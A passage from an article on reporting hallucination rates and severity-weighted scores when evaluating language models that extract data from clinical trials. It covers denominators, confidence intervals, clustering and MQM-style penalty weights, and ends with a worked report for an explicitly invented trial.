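| Funder: industry | nothing | Minor: the funder is not part of the analysis | Major: the doctor may distrust the trial and skip it |

A common method weights each trial by one divided by the variance of its result. If pain scores vary equally in both arms, the variance is proportional to 1/61 + 1/59 with the correct patient count and to 1/59 + 1/59 with the wrong one. The wrong count increases the variance by 1.7 per cent and reduces the trial's weight by 1.6 per cent, which would rarely affect a conclusion.

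Under the absence rule, 45 and "industry" are hallucinated values, while 59 and 24 are incorrect extractions. Of these four errors, the only major one is an incorrect extraction in the meta-analysis and a hallucinated value in the overview. Which kind of error is worse therefore depends on what the same table is used for.

A small change in the plan can change the grades again. If the team also repeated the meta-analysis without industry-funded trials, they would wrongly exclude this trial because of the invented funder, which would then be graded as a major error. Experts should therefore know which analyses the team has planned before they grade a table.

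## Reporting hallucination rates and severity beside F1

F1 doesn't show how many values a model made up, so many studies also report a hallucination rate. This rate means little unless the study states its denominator.

### What the rate is a share of

The 2 hallucinations that Simmons and colleagues found at the UK Health Security Agency illustrate this. One was in the field for participants, which applied to every study except the modelling studies. The other was in a field that applied only to modelling studies, so the two came from different articles. These two errors give three rates:

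| Divided by | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All fields | 2 / 173 | 1.2% |
| Fields not labelled accurate | 2 / 101 | 2.0% |
| All articles | 2 / 24 | 8.3% |

The paper describes the 1.2 per cent as a share "of errors", although the denominator in its table is all fields. The mistake makes little difference here because more than half of the fields had errors. It would matter more in the sepsis study by Oami and colleagues, where fabricated values were 4.6 per cent of the errors but 0.9 per cent of the cells.

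A reader deciding whether to trust a filled cell needs the share of generated values that are hallucinated, the denominator Boudourides used. Someone estimating how many cells will need correction needs the share of all cells. Neither figure can be worked out from the share of errors that are hallucinations alone.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, the reporting checklist for medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent. It also cites a separate finding that 42 per cent of GPT-4 summaries contained hallucinations. The lowest rate matches the one from Asgari and colleagues, who divided the number of hallucinations by the number of sentences. They found 191 hallucinations in 450 notes, so the same notes could have a rate of 1.47 per cent by sentence and as high as 42 per cent by note.

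Evaluators of AI research tools have the same problem. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points to a "citation recall" that covers only sentences already containing a citation. A reader could easily mistake it for the share of relevant papers that the tool found.

### Tables with at least one hallucinated value

If each of n cells is hallucinated with probability r, independently of the others, the share of tables with at least one hallucinated value is 1 − (1 − r)^n.

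| Share of cells hallucinated | 10-cell tables affected | 50-cell tables affected | 200-cell tables affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | almost all |

Real hallucinations may occur in clusters, which lowers the share of tables affected for a given share of hallucinated cells. If 1 per cent of cells are hallucinated, 50-cell tables contain an average of 0.5 hallucinated values. If these always came in groups of five, only 10 per cent of the tables would be affected. A study should report both the share of cells and the share of tables, because one can't be reliably converted into the other.

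### Easy fields and unanswerable fields

The choice of fields can also determine the rate. In *Comment on “Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System”*, Challener and O’Horo (2026) criticise a trial that reported perfect extraction by OpenAI's o3. The tool read the first 10,000 characters of each article and filled seven fields, such as the filename, the theme, the place and a short summary. They point out that the abstract could supply all of these and that no field required a number, such as an effect size. The 100 per cent result is therefore little evidence of how well the tool extracts the fields that reviewers find hard.

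Unanswerable fields affect the rate even more directly. Suppose a model makes up a value for 40 per cent of unanswerable fields and never makes one up elsewhere:

| Answerable fields | Unanswerable fields | Invented values | Share of all cells | Share of unanswerable fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 2 | 2% | 40% |
| 50 | 50 | 20 | 20% | 40% |

The model behaves identically on both forms, but its hallucination rate per cell is ten times higher on the second. Researchers should therefore also report the rate on unanswerable fields alone, and how many such fields there are.

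In a parallel case from chat answers, Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 questions about orthodontics to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. They planted something that does not exist, such as a fictitious brand of bracket, in 45 of the questions. Errors that could change treatment occurred in 26.7 per cent of the responses to these questions and 1.8 per cent of the responses to the rest, or 13.0 per cent overall. If only 10 of the 100 questions had contained a planted item, the same two error rates would have given about 4 per cent overall. Part of the difference between the two groups comes from the scoring, because a response could count as describing a fabricated protocol only if the question contained a false premise.

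### Uncertainty when errors are rare

A rate based on two events is very uncertain. The usual 95 per cent interval for a proportion p in a sample of n is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 2 in 173, it runs from −0.4 to 2.7 per cent, although a rate cannot be negative. The lower limit falls below zero in almost any sample with one, two or three hallucinations. With none, the interval has no width, as if the rate were certainly zero.

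Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this method on simulated evaluations. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the time, and smaller samples did worse. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

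Simmons and colleagues found 2 hallucinations in 173 fields, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.3 to 4.1 per cent. Their result is compatible with rates from about one hallucination in 300 fields to about one in 25.

If a sample of n independent cells contains no hallucinations, the highest plausible rate is about 3/n. The chance of seeing none is (1 − r)^n, where r is the true rate, and this falls to 5 per cent when r is roughly 3/n. A sample of 100 cells with no hallucinations is therefore still consistent with a rate of up to 3 per cent. For very small samples, it is better to solve (1 − r)^n = 0.05 exactly. In the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, Claude 2 correctly reported no data for all three unanswerable fields, but a model that made up a value for 63 per cent of such fields would also get all three right 5 per cent of the time.

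Comparing two systems takes far more data. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of independent cells per system is approximately

7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

With true rates of 1 and 2 per cent, this comes to about 2,300. Most of the expert studies of tables are much smaller, so a small difference they find between two models' hallucination rates is no reason to choose one model over the other.

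Testing both systems on the same cells can reduce the number of cells needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question, because models tend to do badly on the same questions. In the orthodontic test, the rate of treatment-changing errors ranged from 10 to 16 per cent across the five models. A test for differences among the models gave p = 0.68 when it treated all responses as independent, but p = 0.04 when it matched them by question. Llama 3.3 made such errors on six questions where Claude Opus 4.5 did not, and the reverse never happened. However, no two models differed significantly after Allaf and Ozcan corrected for the ten pairwise comparisons.

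### Cells from the same document

These calculations assume that errors in different cells are independent, but a badly scanned or confusing paper can cause many errors at once. For example, in the results from Vivekanantha and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were both fully correct in 315 of 384 fields (82.0 per cent). For seven of the eight papers, both were correct in 39 to 43 of the 48 fields, but for the other paper, both were correct in only 29.

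Miller's formula for such data can be written as

Clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum of D² over all documents),

where n is the number of cells and D is the difference between a document's number of correct cells and the number expected at the average rate. Here the standard error is 3.0 percentage points, compared with 2.0 if the cells were independent. The 95 per cent interval widens from the published 78.2 to 85.9 per cent to about 76 to 88 per cent. The 384 cells carry roughly as much information as 160 independent ones. If hallucinated values clustered to the same degree, detecting the difference between 1 and 2 per cent would take about 5,500 cells per system instead of 2,300.

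Clustering can be stronger than this. Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one on a test with many questions about each passage. Bowyer and colleagues found that the clustered formula also gives misleading intervals when the sample is small. Even the interval of 76 to 88 per cent is therefore probably too narrow for eight papers.

Alternatively, the interval can be calculated by resampling documents, which also works for F1. A program draws documents at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original sample. It keeps all the cells of each document drawn and recalculates the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the scores form the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups in this way. It also treats repeated answers to the same question as a group, because ten runs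 of a model on 173 fields do not produce 1,730 independent observations.

Resampling fails if the sample contains no hallucinations, since every new sample will also contain none. If the sample contains very few, counting affected documents is safer. For the 2 affected articles out of 24, the Wilson interval is 2 to 26 per cent.

### Severity weights from translation

A severity-weighted score gives more penalty points to worse errors, and translators have long experience with such scores.

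Under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework, which dates from 2014, a rater marks each error in a translation and records its type and severity. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, give the default penalties as 0 for a neutral remark, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. The basic score is

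100 × (1 − total penalty / number of words).

A 1,000-word text with four minor errors and one major error has a penalty of 9 and scores 99.1. The pass mark depends on how the text will be used. In their examples, a client might accept 5 penalty points per 1,000 words in a legal translation but 28 in technical help that users write for each other.

The weights were chosen partly for statistical reasons. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared three sets of weights and used 1, 5 and 10 because that set gave the most stable rankings. Stable rankings don't show that a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one.

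The choice of weight can decide which system wins. Suppose one system's table has ten minor errors and another's has three major ones:

| Penalties for minor and major errors | Ten minor errors | Three major errors | Better table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10 | 6 | Three major errors |
| 50 and 150 | 500 | 450 | Three major errors |
| 1 and 5 | 10 | 15 | Ten minor errors |

The ranking changes when a major error weighs more than 3.3 times as much as a minor one. Of two schemes in use, the MQM default is above this threshold, with a ratio of 5, and the European Parliament's is below it, with penalties of 50 and 150, a ratio of 3 (Directorate-General for Translation, *Evaluation of translation assignments*, 2024).

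The denominator needs adapting as well. *LQM* (2026), a recent variant of MQM, divides by the number of words and sets negative scores to zero. If an evaluator replaced words with cells, two major errors would reduce a ten-cell form's score to zero, and further errors would not change it. Reporting penalty points per 100 cells would avoid this. Researchers can also check whether their result depends on the denominator. *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (2026) tried four, including words, characters and segments, and the direction of its main comparison stayed the same.

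### One score or a table of counts

The best argument for a single score is that people have to choose between systems. If one system makes fewer major errors and another makes fewer minor ones, the buyer must weigh major errors against minor ones. Fixing the weights in advance makes that judgement explicit and stops a developer from promoting whichever count looks best.

But a single score doesn't show what went wrong. If a minor error counts as 1 and a major error as 5, the four wrong values in the invented trial have a penalty of 8 for both the meta-analysis and the doctor's quick overview, since three errors are minor and one is major in each case. The major error is a misread length of treatment for the meta-analysis, but an invented funder for the overview.

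Averages can also hide rare but serious errors. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested three models on the ancient Greek of the physician Galen. Two passages had respectable mean scores of 86.7 and 89.5, yet all three models made critical errors in both. The study therefore also applied a stricter scheme that fails any translation with a critical error. This rule is too strict for large tables, because if one cell in a thousand contained a critical error, 39 per cent of 500-cell tables would fail.

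Counts by type and severity are the better default, because readers can calculate a score from the counts but not the reverse. Freitag and colleagues give the same reason for listing every error, and they print the penalties for major and minor errors beside the total. In their Chinese-to-English test, one human translation had the highest penalty for minor errors of the ten systems but the second-lowest for major errors.

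Grading errors by severity changed the comparison between models in the orthodontic test. Under the looser of two definitions, the share of responses with any hallucination ranged from 73 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100 per cent for Llama 3.3. Most of this gap came from citations that Allaf and Ozcan could not verify, and 78 of the 500 responses counted as hallucinated only because a database lookup had failed. The 27-point gap shrank to 6 points for errors that could change treatment. Allaf and Ozcan decided for themselves which errors belonged in that class. When they tried six different boundaries for it, the overall hallucination rate was always higher than the rate of these serious errors, but the ratio varied from 2.1 to 7.9 depending on the boundary.

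### What studies report in practice

An early evaluation already reported hallucinations beside precision, though for the reverse task of describing a table in words. Moosavi, Rücklé and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Reason for Text Generation from Scientific Tables*, split the descriptions of 58 tables into single statements. The models were BART and T5-large, which are now of historical interest only. Each statement received one of four labels:

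- **Entailed:** it matches a statement in the reference description.
- **Extra:** it is correct according to the table, but the reference lacks it.
- **Incorrect:** it concerns the table's content but is false.
- **Hallucinated:** it has nothing to do with the table.

Precision was the entailed share of all generated statements, correctness was the entailed and extra share together, and the hallucination rate was the hallucinated share. T5-large had these results with two sizes of training set:

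| Training set | Recall | Precision | Correctness | Hallucination rate | Remainder (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | about 0.4 |
| Large | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | about 0.6 |

The larger training set seems to have replaced some irrelevant statements with false ones about the right subject, a change that appears in the other columns but not in precision or recall. Rounding to one decimal place makes the size of this shift uncertain. Precision is low partly because the reference lacked many of the correct statements. The same four labels would suit the filled cells of a structured summary, with "extra" for true values that the reference doesn't list.

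Studies of newer models often report less. Vivekanantha and colleagues did not count hallucinations separately, so their results give only an upper limit on wholly invented answers. Judging by the fields each model got wrong outright, that limit is 6.5 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Partly correct answers could also contain invented details.

The published counts are detailed enough to check the headline result. According to the abstract, at least one of the two models was fully correct in 365 fields (95.1 per cent), but the breakdown by paper and the results by domain both add up to 339 (88.3 per cent).

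*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol for testing how well Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracts data from 100 trials of treatments for children, and has no results yet. The researchers plan to report F1 and to grade errors as inconsequential, minor or major. They mention fabricated data only as an example of a major error, alongside misplaced data, and do not plan to count it separately. A person will check Claude's output before the comparison, so the main results will not show how often Claude fabricates data.

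The protocol accounts for one kind of dependence between cells. Of the 70 fields per trial, 26 depend on another field. For example, a model that picks the wrong primary outcome will also report the wrong result for it. The researchers will count only the first error. However, their sample-size calculation treats the other 44 fields from each trial as independent.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, published in March 2026, calls for much of what these studies leave out. Its 24 items include 95 per cent confidence intervals where applicable, a sample size based on a power calculation, agreement between experts and a justified method for detecting hallucinations. Of the 216 publications its developers reviewed, 211 cited no reporting standard.

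The checklist's published description of the hallucination item includes no instruction to state a denominator, although the wide range of rates in the checklist's introduction shows why researchers should state one. All 11 experts on the panel worked in one country, and nobody had tried the checklist on real papers before it was published. It was written for prose summaries, so it has no item for unanswerable fields.

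### A report for the invented trial

The short report below includes all of this for the ten cells of the invented trial. It is written for a team that pools pain scores from trials with up to 12 weeks of treatment. A real report would also give the model, its version, the test date and the agreement between raters.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Cells | 10 from one document (8 answerable, 2 unanswerable) |
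| Values entered | 8 |
| Precision, recall and F1 | 0.50 each; a wrong value counts as FP and FN, and shared blanks are ignored |
| Rule for hallucinated values | Absence rule: the value comes from nowhere in the trial report |
| Hallucinated values | 2 of 8 values entered (25%); 2 of 10 cells (20%) |
| Unanswerable fields filled | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Unlisted true values | 0 |
| 95% interval | None: one document cannot show how the rate varies between documents |

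The severity grades apply only to this meta-analysis. The missing number of adverse events is a minor error because the team pools only pain scores.

| Type of error | Minor | Major | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect extraction | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hallucinated value | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Omission | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A list of the errors completes the report:

| Field | Model's table | Source | Source answers the field | Value comes from the source | Severity |
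|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in drug arm | 59 | 61 | yes | yes | Minor |
| Length of treatment | 24 weeks | 12 weeks | yes | yes | Major |
| Mean age | 45 | 54 | yes | no | Minor |
| Serious adverse events | (empty) | 7 | yes | (no value) | Minor |
| Funder | industry | nothing | no | no | Minor |

With this list, a reader who prefers the no-answer rule can count one hallucinated value instead of two, and a doctor who wants a quick overview can regrade the invented funder as a major error.
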